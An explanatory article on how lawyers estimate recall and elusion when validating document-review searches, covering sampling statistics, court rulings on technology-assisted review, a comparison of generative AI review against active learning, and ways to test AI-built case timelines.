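Suppose a search finds 18,000 responsive documents and sets 900,000 aside. A lawyer reads a random 1,500 of the 900,000 and finds 3 that are responsive. Elusion, the share of set-aside documents that are responsive, is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. At that rate, the search missed about 1,800 responsive documents. Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the search found, is about 18,000/19,800, or 91%.

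Another random sample of 1,500 documents might easily have contained one responsive document or six. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%. The last row of the table shows what the same sample would mean if the search had found only 2,000 responsive documents.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
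| Elusion | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.58% |
| Documents missed | about 370 | 1,800 | about 5,200 |
| Recall, if the search found 18,000 | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| Recall, if the search found 2,000 | 84% | 53% | 28% |

Elusion is only 0.2% in both cases, but in the second the search missed nearly half of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues say that people often mistake elusion for the inverse of recall, so that 3% elusion would mean 97% recall. The two rates have different denominators, so a party that reports only its elusion rate tells the other side very little about how much of the relevant material the search missed.

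If none of the 1,500 sampled documents is responsive, the search may still have missed some. A rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the upper limit on elusion, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.2%. That limit allows for 1,800 missed documents, so recall could be as low as 53% for the search that found only 2,000.

The alternative is to sample the whole collection, which Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for most cases. A random sample of 1,500 from all 918,000 documents would contain about 32 responsive ones, of which the search would typically have found 29. That gives the same estimate of 91%, with an interval from about 75% to 98%. The interval is almost the same as before because both samples would include about three missed documents. Sampling the whole collection also checks whether the 18,000 documents the search found are responsive, whereas the elusion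 calculation assumes they all are.

### Why rare documents make the test expensive

Richness is the share of a collection that is responsive. In the example it is about 2%, so a lawyer reading a random sample of the whole collection has to read about 50 documents to find one responsive document, and only responsive documents can be used to estimate recall.

Ahmadia and colleagues explain that measuring recall to within five percentage points takes a sample containing 385 responsive documents. Many lawyers believe that 385 documents of any kind are enough. If 10% of the collection is responsive, finding 385 responsive documents takes a sample of about 3,850. At 2%, it takes about 19,000, or some 320 hours of reading at a minute each. A somewhat smaller sample will do if recall is well above 50%, but the amount of reading still rises steeply as the share of responsive documents falls.

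Parties sometimes agree on samples that are too small to estimate recall. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (Peck, 2015), a dispute between two mining companies, both sides agreed on a formula for samples with a margin of error of two points. For a million documents and an assumed richness of 50%, the formula gives a sample of 2,395 documents. But the parties can also enter their own estimate of richness, and at 2% the sample shrinks to 188 documents, of which fewer than four are likely to be responsive. A sample that small can show that richness is below about 4%, but it is almost useless for estimating recall.

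Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that when few documents in a case are responsive, parties either pay for larger samples or accept wide intervals for recall, the share of responsive documents that the search found. In their example, 2% of 500,000 documents are responsive, and a sample of 1,500 from the set-aside pile contains 10 responsive documents. Estimated recall is 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 responsive documents as known, when it was estimated from an earlier sample with its own error. Ranges are also wide in real cases. In a 2026 comparison by the law firm Redgrave, a random sample of 1,000 documents held 73 responsive ones, which put the older tool's recall between 52% and 75%.

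### Stopping when the sample looks good

Teams often review until they think they are done, then sample the documents they have not read and stop if the result is good enough. Otherwise, they add the sample to the software's training data, review more and sample again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this makes the final estimate too optimistic, because the team is more likely to stop on a lucky sample than an unlucky one.

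Suppose a team will stop only if a sample of 300 unread documents contains no responsive ones, and that true elusion is 0.5%. One such sample has a 22% chance of containing none. If the team drew five samples and its extra reviewing between them did not lower elusion, the chance that at least one would contain none is 72%. In practice the extra reviewing would lower elusion, so the bias would be smaller, but nobody could tell from the last sample how much of the improvement was real.

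Under the protocol in Rio Tinto, one company's lawyers would sample the documents that the software had rejected. If they overturned too many of its decisions, they would repeat the training and sampling until the overturn rate fell within the margin of error.

The bias is present even with a single sample, if the team checks its progress against that sample after every batch. Lewis and colleagues give a simple example in which the team aims for 50% recall and stops when it has found half of a sample of 10 responsive documents. On average, its actual recall at that point is about 45%. With 100 responsive documents in the sample, the average is 49.5%, so a large sample nearly removes this kind of bias, though the recall of any one review remains uncertain.

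Their remedy is to decide in advance how many of the sample's responsive documents the review has to find. The team draws a random sample from the whole collection, and people other than the main reviewers label it. The main review then proceeds in any order and stops when it has come across the required number. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, the requirements are:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must find before it stops | Share |
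|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A small sample takes less labelling but makes the review longer. If the sample contains 14 responsive documents, the review must find all of them before it can stop, so a single hard-to-find document or labelling mistake could keep reviewers reading for weeks. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of Reuters news articles on nine topics. On one topic, the worst-case total effort was 14 times higher with 14 responsive documents in the sample than with 30. The smallest sample took the least total effort only on a topic so rare that reviewers had to label about 410 other documents to find each responsive one for the sample. News articles are tidier than company email, so the effort saved in a lawsuit could differ, but the guarantee comes from probability theory and doesn't depend on the documents.

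Lewis worked for a review-software company. The rule can also help parties who mistrust one another, because the side doing the search cannot choose when to stop.

### Reading the sample blind

A reviewer has to decide which documents in the sample are responsive, and their expectations can affect those decisions. A lawyer who knows that the software rejected all 1,500 documents will be inclined to agree with it on the doubtful ones. If the lawyer in the example marked two of the three responsive documents as not responsive, elusion would drop to 0.07% and the estimate of missed documents to 600, while recall would rise to 97%.

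A blind reader doesn't know how anyone labelled a document before, or whether it came from the accepted or rejected pile. The sample has to mix documents from both piles, because a reader who receives only rejected documents can guess that they were rejected.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the same reviewers' decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops and measure how well it did. If those reviewers wrongly believe that a kind of document is irrelevant, the software learns the mistake and the test repeats it, so measured recall is high even though the review missed those documents. They propose building blind assessments into the review itself, in a way that also allows them to estimate the recall people would have achieved by reading everything. They tried this in litigation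 over the pre-collapse accounts of a major insurance company.

Comparing TAR with manual review is useful because a recall figure depends on who labels the sample. One strict lawyer's labels might give a recall of 75% where another lawyer's give 85%, but if the same lawyer labels the sample for both methods, the difference between them is still informative.

Expert reviewers still need such controls. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed experienced barristers reviewing documents for a major Irish case. They found several odd patterns of behaviour that could have had a significant effect if nobody had controlled for them.

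Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a blind first reading, then a second in which the reader sees the original label wherever it differs from their own and may change their mind. The second reading would correct accidental mistakes, but it also reintroduces some of the bias, because a reader has more reason to move towards the original label than away from it. They advise keeping a log of every change, and a careful opponent would ask for recall calculated with both the blind labels and the revised ones.

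### What courts require

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) requires a lawyer or party to sign each response to a discovery request. The signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the response is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable given the needs of the case, the money at stake and the importance of the issues. The rule sets no minimum recall and doesn't mention sampling. Courts have decided case by case how it applies to software.

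*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012) was the first US ruling to approve TAR. Judge Andrew Peck held that lawyers may use it in appropriate cases if they design a suitable process with quality control testing. The defendant had about 3 million documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery*, the defendant's lawyers trained the software on a random sample of 2,399 documents plus others from keyword searches that both sides suggested, then checked it in seven rounds of 500 documents. Peck also thought a court was unlikely to be able to approve a stopping point before anyone had seen the software's results.

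In Rio Tinto, three years later, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR on its own documents. He named three ways for the other side to check the result without seeing the training documents: an estimate of recall at the end, a search for gaps in what it had received, and samples from the documents labelled non-responsive. He also said that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because the cost of arguing about it would discourage its use. Grossman and Cormack report that courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have also approved TAR.

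Lawyers repeatedly argue over which side should have to look for the gaps. In a 2014 case that Peck cites, the US Tax Court told the tax authority that it could file a motion later if it could support a belief that the other side's response was incomplete. That is hard to do without seeing the rejected documents. In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt (2018), the parties disputed whether the defendant had to run an elusion test or the plaintiff had to point to gaps. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the ruling for its explanation of why the test is useful.

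The most detailed court-ordered test comes from a price-fixing case against chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018). The order bears the signature of Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case. It requires a sample of 3,000 documents, which a lawyer who knows the case labels blind. If the party used TAR, 500 come from the documents its reviewers marked responsive, 500 from those they read and rejected, and 2,000 from those nobody read. Here is how the calculation might go, with invented figures:

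| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Read and rejected | 80,000 | 500 | 25 | 4,000 |
| Never read | 820,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,640 |

Recall is 18,000 divided by the total of 23,640, or 76%. An elusion test on the unread pile alone would have given 92%, because it would have left out the 4,000 documents that people had read and wrongly rejected.

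If the party used no software, the order still requires a sample of 3,000 documents, 2,500 of them from the rejected pile. Either way, the other side receives the full table of results and a copy of every responsive document in the sample, except privileged ones such as lawyers' advice, so it can judge for itself whether the missed documents matter.

The parties can also disagree about the size of the sample. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a two-point margin of error, and the defendants wanted 95% with five points, according to the law firm Sidley. By the usual formula for a proportion, the plaintiffs' terms would require reading about 3,400 documents and the defendants' 385. The parties also disputed whether to measure recall or elusion.

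### How much recall is enough

The Broiler Chicken order calls an estimate that the review found 70% to 80% of the relevant documents "consistent with" an adequate review, provided that an expert has labelled the sample blind. A review can still be adequate with a lower figure or inadequate with a higher one, because the kind of documents missed also matters. A hundred missed copies of a newsletter matter less than one email in which two producers discuss prices. If the sample suggests that many important, non-duplicate documents are still missing, the review has to continue.

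Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the recall target for a review should depend on the stakes rather than default to 75% or 80%, so a large patent case might justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. Courts have mostly avoided setting a number. In 2024, a judge in the litigation over assaults on Uber passengers ordered the company to disclose recall and richness but declined to set a required percentage for either.

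Lawyers aren't expected to find every responsive document, partly because the rules ask for a reasonable search in proportion to the case. In 2014 a New York federal court described a large document production as "a herculean undertaking" and said nobody should expect perfection. Each additional point of recall also requires more review than the last, since the remaining responsive documents are increasingly far apart in the ranking.

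Perfect recall also cannot be measured, because experts disagree about which documents are responsive. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimate that if one expert read an entire collection and a second expert judged the result, recall and precision would each be about 65%. Recall of 75% measured blind is therefore a good result, and if one side claims 98%, the other should ask who labelled the sample.

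There is also a self-interested reason to stop at the agreed figure. Lewis and colleagues point out that a company that would prefer to hand over nothing, but must hand over 80%, is not pleased when its supplier delivers 90%. A target can therefore act as a ceiling, and the searching party knows best which documents would come next.

### The stages that escape testing

Grossman and Cormack's main complaint in 2021 was that lawyers test the software but not the steps before and after it. In a typical search, keywords cut down the collection, TAR ranks what is left, and people read the top-ranked documents and decide what to hand over. Each stage can miss responsive documents. If keywords keep 70% of them, the software finds 80% of those and the reviewers correctly label 75% of those, overall recall is 70% × 80% × 75%, or 42%, but a party that tests only the software can report 80%.

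Multiplying the stages' recall rates is correct only if each rate is measured on the documents that reached that stage. The three percentages are illustrations, and documents that contain the obvious keywords may well be easier for software to find. But the direction of the error is certain, because no later stage can recover a document that an earlier one removed.

The worked example has the same weakness. Suppose that keywords had already excluded 2 million documents before TAR began, and that a sample of 1,500 of those also contained 3 responsive documents. That would mean another 4,000 missed documents, and recall would fall from 91% to 76%, but the elusion test on the 900,000 would give the same result.

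The evidence that the untested stages need testing is strong. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study found only a fifth of the relevant documents with keywords, and Grossman and Cormack found in 2011 that human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues, who come from the software side, agree that few parties check a review in which people read everything. Grossman and Cormack have an interest in the matter, since they developed one of the leading TAR methods and Grossman runs an e-discovery consultancy, but their complaint doesn't depend on their method being the best.

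Peck's remark that TAR should not face a higher standard could be met by testing every search method or none. The Broiler Chicken order requires tests for all of them, but only in part. It applies the same 3,000-document sample to manual review as to TAR, but it defines the collection as the documents left after keyword filtering, on the assumption that the filtering was adequate. The parties had to negotiate the keywords rather than test them. Each side searching its files had to propose terms with synonyms and common spellings, and the other side could ask for more. Each side could also ask the other to search a few people's email without applying keywords first.

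Testing the keywords as well would mean sampling the documents they excluded. Responsive documents are usually rarest there, which makes the sample least informative and probably explains some of the reluctance. An easier check is to run a new search term over the excluded documents. In Deal Genius v. O2Cool (2023), running one additional term on the documents set aside produced results that cast doubt on the elusion test. This kind of search can show that documents were missed, but not how many.

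Grossman and Cormack doubt that any sample of practical size can certify a single review. They say that a sample of 385 or even 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success, and that researchers designed recall (the share of relevant documents found) for comparing methods under controlled conditions. They want courts to ask whether scientists have already tested the party's method and whether the party followed it as tested, much as doctors rely on drug trials instead of proving a drug again on each patient. This requires someone to decide which methods have passed. Grossman wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021) that, as of that January, no organisation had taken responsibility for setting standards for technology-assisted review (TAR) or certifying tools and tests.

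## Is generative AI better at document review, and who decides what is relevant?

The law firm Redgrave reported in June 2026 that a generative AI tool had found 88% of the responsive documents in a test collection, while a conventional review by 24 people using older software had found 64%. Cormack and Grossman replied that most of the gap came from the reviewers, not the software. Both figures depend on one expert's view of which documents were responsive.

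### The Redgrave comparison

Redgrave used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. The test for responsiveness was hard. Keeling, one of Redgrave's managing partners, explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioid sales was not enough to make a document responsive.

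In the conventional review, Relativity's active learning software chose the order in which junior lawyers read the documents. They read 34,409, and only those they marked responsive counted as found. The work took 1,123 hours. The lawyers were on Cimplifi's team and did not know they were part of a study, according to the company's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

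In the generative review, one lawyer spent 18 hours writing and testing instructions for another Relativity product, aiR for Review, which uses a language model. aiR labelled every document, and nobody checked its labels before they became final.

An expert then read a random 1,000 documents without seeing either set of labels and marked 73 as responsive. The published percentages imply these counts:

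| | aiR | Active learning with junior lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled responsive, of the 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference in recall, since the confidence intervals (78% to 94% and 52% to 75%) don't overlap. Relativity sells both tools and uses the study to promote the newer one. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% cut in review hours.

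### The same test on equal terms

Cormack and Grossman object that Redgrave let junior lawyers overrule one tool but not the other. They recalculated recall for both tools under both arrangements:

| | Junior lawyers have the last word | Software has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 87.7% |
| Active learning | 64.4% | 97.2% |

Redgrave compared the top right figure with the bottom left one. The active learning software passed about 71 of the expert's 73 documents to the junior lawyers, who rejected about 24 of them. If the same lawyers had screened aiR's choices, its recall would have fallen below 60%.

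The 97.2% figure makes the older software look better than it was, though. To reach it, Redgrave would have had to hand over 34,409 documents, three quarters of the collection, and by the expert's standard fewer than one in ten would have been responsive. Using the aiR labels, it would have handed over about 10,000. Cormack and Grossman concede that using active learning this way would probably be disproportionate because of the cost.

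Cormack and Grossman's better comparison is with S-CAL, a version of continuous active learning in which people label only a fixed sample. They trained it on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, and its results matched aiR's to within sampling error. At the junior lawyers' pace, 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours for aiR's instructions but far less than 1,123 hours. Neither the labeling nor the instruction writing has to take longer for a larger collection. S-CAL ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer, after less than an hour of preparation. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much usage its subscription covers or what extra use costs, so they couldn't compare the full costs.

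S-CAL also lets the user choose a level of recall. The aiR tool sorts documents into categories, which leaves two practical cut-offs. It reaches 87.7% recall only if documents labelled "marginal" and even "error" are counted as responsive, and no cut-off raises its recall above 90%.

Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL and have advocated machine-learning review for more than a decade. They tested S-CAL by simulation on existing labels, not in a live review. Still, Redgrave gave them the data, and the point about unequal treatment follows from Redgrave's own design.

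Redgrave's comparison is still useful for a client choosing between the two services as firms usually sell them. The conventional service includes the junior lawyers, and it missed 26 of the 73 documents. The reply shows that the client could get a similar improvement by keeping older software and no longer letting the junior lawyers make the final decisions on relevance. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Redgrave attributes the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

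The two sides also disagree about aiR's 29% precision. Keeling attributes it partly to the small share of responsive documents, 7.3%. Cormack and Grossman point to 2009 tests in which machine-learning methods reached 67% to 88% precision even though only 0.3% to 1.5% of the documents were relevant. Those requests may have been easier to interpret than Redgrave's, but a small share of relevant documents doesn't by itself force precision as low as aiR's.

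The junior team's own quality check had missed the problem. Cameron reports that when the team sampled the documents it had set aside, it estimated that it had found 100% of the responsive material. Team members had read and rejected most of the missing documents, and the check could not detect errors of that kind.

### Recall against whose judgement?

Of the 1,000 sampled documents, the junior lawyers marked about 124 as responsive and the expert marked 73. Both sides marked about 48 of the 149 documents that at least one of them had marked, an overlap of 32%. The two sides gave the same label to about 90% of the sample, but both considered most of those documents irrelevant.

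Recall depends on whose labels are used as the answer key. With the expert's labels as the key, the junior lawyers found 48 of 73 responsive documents, or 66%. With the junior lawyers' labels as the key, the expert found 48 of 124, or 39%. These figures don't show which side read the request correctly. The expert has more authority because of experience and because a court would probably give the expert's reading more weight.

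Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16%, on documents requested by the US Department of Justice, to 35%, among retired analysts. A state archivist who judged the same documents twice was also inconsistent, with an overlap of 60% to 81% between rounds, depending on the category.

Redgrave's expert also changed some of his decisions after the blind reading, when he looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had accepted, this time with aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, Cameron notes, six more to borderline. Keeling presents the ten as documents that the AI helped a human expert to catch. Measured against the revised count of 83 responsive documents, the expert's blind reading had found 88%, about the same as aiR.

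Cameron doubts that the expert's changes were all corrections. Nobody senior to the expert judged whether aiR's reasons were right or merely persuasive. The expert also did not reconsider the roughly nine documents that he had accepted and aiR had rejected, so the second look could only bring the answer key closer to aiR's labels. A fairer experiment would show the expert arguments on every disagreement, including some written to defend a wrong label, and have a second expert judge the same documents without any arguments. If the first expert moved towards the wrong labels about as often as the right ones, aiR's reasons would be a poor check on human reviewers.

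Even when one person judges two methods blind, the difference between them can depend on who wrote the instructions. If the lawyer who instructed aiR happened to read the request as the expert did, and the 24 human reviewers read it differently, aiR had an advantage. Redgrave used one expert, one set of instructions and one review team, so its result can't separate this effect from the quality of the software. Repeating the test with several of each would help. A ranking that stayed the same whichever expert judged relevance would be much more convincing than any single recall figure.

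Vendors' own results need the same caution. Syllo, which sells a review system that combines several language models, reported average recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over ten reviews, according to ChannelBiz's *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review*. Syllo's *Agentic Document Review* (2025) discloses in a footnote that a professor quoted in the article praising the system is a research advisor to the company. These scores are far above the usual agreement between two professionals, so the people who marked the samples must have interpreted the requests almost exactly as the system did, which is easier if they also helped to instruct it.

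### What courts have accepted

At the start of 2026, no court had approved generative AI for deciding which documents are responsive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). One did on 30 June, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 keyword searches, then let the generative AI tool aiR make the final decision on whether each of the remaining 204,444 documents was responsive. People would check only samples from each category.

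The plaintiffs asked Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn's keyword filtering, make it run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and make it disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human checkers. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that she refused all three requests. The plaintiffs had not shown that any particular keyword search was deficient, and running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes.

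On the test results, Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, and the parties' existing agreement required them to disclose only that they were using TAR. She would not order further disclosure without evidence of a specific gap in what LinkedIn had produced. Like the tax authority in the 2014 case, the plaintiffs would have to find such a gap without seeing the rejected documents.

Andrew Peck, the retired judge who first approved TAR, and a colleague at DLA Piper (2026) described the order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. But the plaintiffs never challenged that part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether aiR was accurate enough. Her order also doesn't bind other courts. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that earlier TAR rulings split over disclosure, so another judge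 could require more disclosure.

The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal was more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025, neither requiring nor banning AI-assisted review. It said the technology was not experimental or generally inappropriate when used to supplement human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether it could handle that case's complexity.

Parties can agree to much more than courts have ordered. About a week after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge in the same district approved a protocol the parties had negotiated in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright case about books used to train AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to select documents must disclose its prompts and send the other side any change within three business days. It must also sample the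 documents the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which by the usual formula means reading about 2,400 documents.

The protocol also requires the party to report recall, precision and elusion, and to check for hallucinations. If elusion exceeds 3%, the two sides must meet and the party must take corrective measures. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger calls that threshold "pretty aggressive" and says she would never have agreed to the terms. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers who want this information to negotiate for it at the start of a case, since the LinkedIn plaintiffs could not get it later.

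A review can meet the 3% elusion limit and still miss many responsive documents. Redgrave's conventional review would have held back 880 documents in the sample, 26 of them responsive. Its elusion was just under 3%, so it would have met the limit, but it missed more than a third of the documents the expert wanted. The recall figure would reveal this only if someone like the expert read the sample, since the junior lawyers' own check had put recall at 100%.

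## How could a timeline or summary be tested in the same way?

Someone who hasn't seen the timeline could read a random sample of pages from the record, list the material events on them, then check how many the timeline includes. That share estimates the timeline's recall, much as a sample of documents is used to estimate the recall of a search. The estimate is rougher than in document review, because people disagree about what counts as one event and an important event may appear on only one page. The test can expose a poor timeline with about a tenth of the work of reading everything, but it can't show that a timeline includes the one event that decides a case.

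### What changes when the unit is an event

In document review, the collection is a fixed set of files, and the search either returned a file or didn't. The pages of a record are also fixed and countable, so random sampling can still be used, as can blind reading and confidence intervals.

Events are harder to count because someone first has to decide what one event is. In *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026) built timelines of hospital stays and defined an event as any health-related mention about the patient that makes sense on its own and has a place in time. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) extracted 15,891 events from 52 hospital discharge summaries, about one for every six words. A lawyer's chronology of the same stays would be far shorter. The entry "12 March: buyer complains of damage and demands a refund" is one event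 under some rules and two under others, so the same timeline can have different recall depending on the rules.

The tester also has to decide which events are material, since a good timeline leaves out trivial ones on purpose.

A ready-made list of events would avoid much of this work. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) derives one by rule from patients' sensor data. For example, any heart rate below 50 or above 90 beats a minute is an event, and recall is the share of such events that the summary mentions. A lawyer could do the same with bank statements or phone logs, perhaps by listing every payment above a certain sum. This method doesn't work for prose. Kumar and colleagues found that 35.1% of the events in their text timelines had no counterpart in the hospital's tables of tests, drugs and procedures. Dou and colleagues found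 that fixed checklists leave gaps too.

### A test on 400 pages

Suppose software has built a timeline from a record of 12,000 pages. The test could go like this:

1. The organiser saves a copy of the timeline and writes down what counts as an event, what makes one material, and what counts as a match.
2. A program draws 400 pages at random from the whole record, including any files that the timeline software failed to process.
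3. A lawyer who knows the dispute but has not seen the timeline lists every material event on those pages, with its date, and grades its importance.
4. A second person looks for each event in the timeline and marks it as present, misdated or missing.

The lawyer can read the rest of a document to understand a sampled page, but lists only the events on that page. Events are graded before the search because a person who already knows an event is missing may be tempted to call it minor.

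Suppose the 400 pages contain 60 material events, and the timeline includes 51 of them with the right date. Estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 92%. At three minutes a page, reading the sample takes 20 hours. Reading the whole record at one minute a page would take 200 hours. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would require about 200 events, or about 1,300 pages.

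The stopping rule that Lewis and colleagues devised for document review works here as a pass mark. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, the organiser would need to find 54 of the 60 events in the timeline, so this timeline fails.

Recall for critical events should be measured separately. If 12 of the 60 events are critical and the timeline includes 11 of them, recall for critical events is 92%, with a confidence interval of about 65% to 99%. The missing event is more useful than the percentage because someone can find out why it is missing. The software may have rejected the file, or the lawyer's account of the dispute may have left out the issue. Adding the nine missing events by hand would raise the score on this sample to 100% without improving the timeline's coverage of the other 11,600 pages, so a repaired timeline should be tested on a new sample.

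The lawyer's list of 60 events will also have gaps. Suppose another lawyer reads the same 400 pages separately and lists 55 events, 44 of which are also on the original list. The original lawyer found 80% of the other's events, which suggests that the pages contain about 75 events in total. Between them the two lawyers listed 71, so both probably missed about four. The number missed is higher if they tend to overlook the same inconspicuous lines. These gaps can't be estimated from a single reader's list. Kumar and colleagues had three medical experts list the events in 40 discharge summaries, but only one expert read each summary, so the study can't show how much the lists depend on who made them.

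### Repeated events and crowded pages

The 85% is too high if the timeline mostly captures events that come up again and again. An event on a single page has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the sample. An event that ten pages mention has a 29% chance, and the software also has ten opportunities to notice it. Suppose 40 of the 60 events appear on ten pages each and the other 20 on one page each:

| | Events in the sample | Of those, in the timeline | Events in the record that each one represents | Estimated events in the record | Estimated events in the timeline |
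|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ten pages | 40 | 39 | 3.5 | 139 | 136 |
| On one page | 20 | 12 | 30 | 600 | 360 |
| Total | 60 | 51 | | 739 | 496 |

Recall is now 496/739, or 67%. The interval widens to about 49% to 81% because the estimate depends mainly on 20 events. If the one missing critical event is on a single page, the best estimate is that the timeline lacks about 30 critical events, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 170.

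Weighting takes extra work, because someone has to search the record and count the pages that mention each of the 60 events. It also provides a check, since the table implies that the timeline has about 496 entries for material events. If it has only 150 entries in all, something is wrong. The lawyer may have divided events more finely than the software did.

Events also cluster on certain pages. Most pages of a case file contain nothing material, but one page of minutes may record four decisions, and if the software skips that page, the timeline loses all four. Suppose the 60 events came from 15 pages with four events each, and events on the same page tended moderately to be included or missed together (a correlation of 0.3). They would carry about as much information as 32 unrelated events, and the interval around the unweighted 85% would widen to about 69% to 94%. A simple way to allow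 for this is to redraw the sampled pages many times, keeping each page's events together, and see how much the result varies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* does this with whole consultations.

### Pages the timeline never cites

The lawyer can run the equivalent of an elusion test on a timeline by reading a sample of the pages that no entry cites. Suppose the entries cite 1,500 of the 12,000 pages. The lawyer reads 300 of the other 10,500 and finds six material events missing from the timeline, each on a single page. That is one for every 50 pages, which suggests about 210 missing events, with a range of roughly 100 to 450.

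In document review, every responsive document among the rejected ones is a miss. With a timeline, however, an event on an uncited page may still be included with a citation to another page, so a reviewer has to check the timeline for each event before counting it as missing. Sampling only uncited pages concentrates the reading where most gaps are likely to be, but it overlooks omitted events on cited pages. Relativity's limit of nine facts per document could cause such gaps, so the sample should include some cited pages too.

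Neither sample shows whether the entries are right. For that, someone has to open the source behind each entry, or behind a random selection, and compare the two on the date, the names, any hedges and who made the claim. The checker should use the original page image, not the extracted text. At three minutes each, 496 entries would take about 25 hours.

A model could shorten this work, but people still have to check its findings. The model that Zhang and colleagues used to grade their 52 summaries flagged 262 possible errors, and human reviewers upheld 39. It was much better at identifying which summaries contained any error (kappa 0.77), so it could help reviewers decide which to read first.

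### One decisive event

If a lawyer checked 300 events and found every one in the timeline, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the record's events could still be missing, or about seven events in the weighted example. The lawyer would have to read about 2,000 pages to find 300 events.

The odds are much worse for a particular event. If the only evidence of a conversation is on one page, a sample of 400 pages has a 3.3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require sampling 11,400 of the 12,000 pages. Even if five pages mention it, a 95% chance of drawing at least one would require about 5,400 pages.

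Targeted searches use what the lawyer knows about the case. *FOMO and eDiscovery* (Buchanan, Forrest and Webber, 2019) describes how lawyers who receive documents from the other side check those that software has ranked low. They run keyword and similarity searches, and read every document that comes from a key person, dates from an important time or is of a particular type. The paper says this "virtually always" turns up something useful but gives no figures, and Buchanan represents plaintiffs.

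Their example is an email exchange between two senior executives at the drug company Merck about the label that the US Food and Drug Administration wanted for Merck's painkiller Vioxx. One email called the label "ugly cubed". The exchange undermined Merck's defence that it had cooperated with the regulator to warn about heart risks, and lawyers used it in a dozen or more trials. Buchanan and colleagues believe ranking software would have scored the exchange low. This is only a guess, but the words quoted from the emails have little in common with a formal discussion of drug safety.

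To test a timeline, a lawyer might read everything from the week of the dismissal, all the messages between the two main people, and documents from any month in which the timeline has no entries. They could also rerun the software with the other side's account of the dispute. The results can't go into the recall estimate, because the lawyer chose where to look. But the lawyer is more likely to find a decisive email by spending an extra 20 hours this way than by reading another 400 random pages.

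### Does a missing fifth matter?

Herbert Roitblat, a researcher who worked at the email security company Mimecast, thinks lawyers worry too much about missed documents. A lawsuit depends on the information in the documents, and several documents often contain the same information. A search that misses a fifth of the documents may therefore still find every topic.

Roitblat (2020, *Is there something I'm missing?*) tested this by mixing 1,676 social media posts containing subtly prejudiced remarks with 2,000 other posts. A program grouped the prejudiced posts into 100 topics by their vocabulary. Search software then found 81% of these posts, and those it found covered all 100 topics. A simulation of continuous active learning gave the same result.

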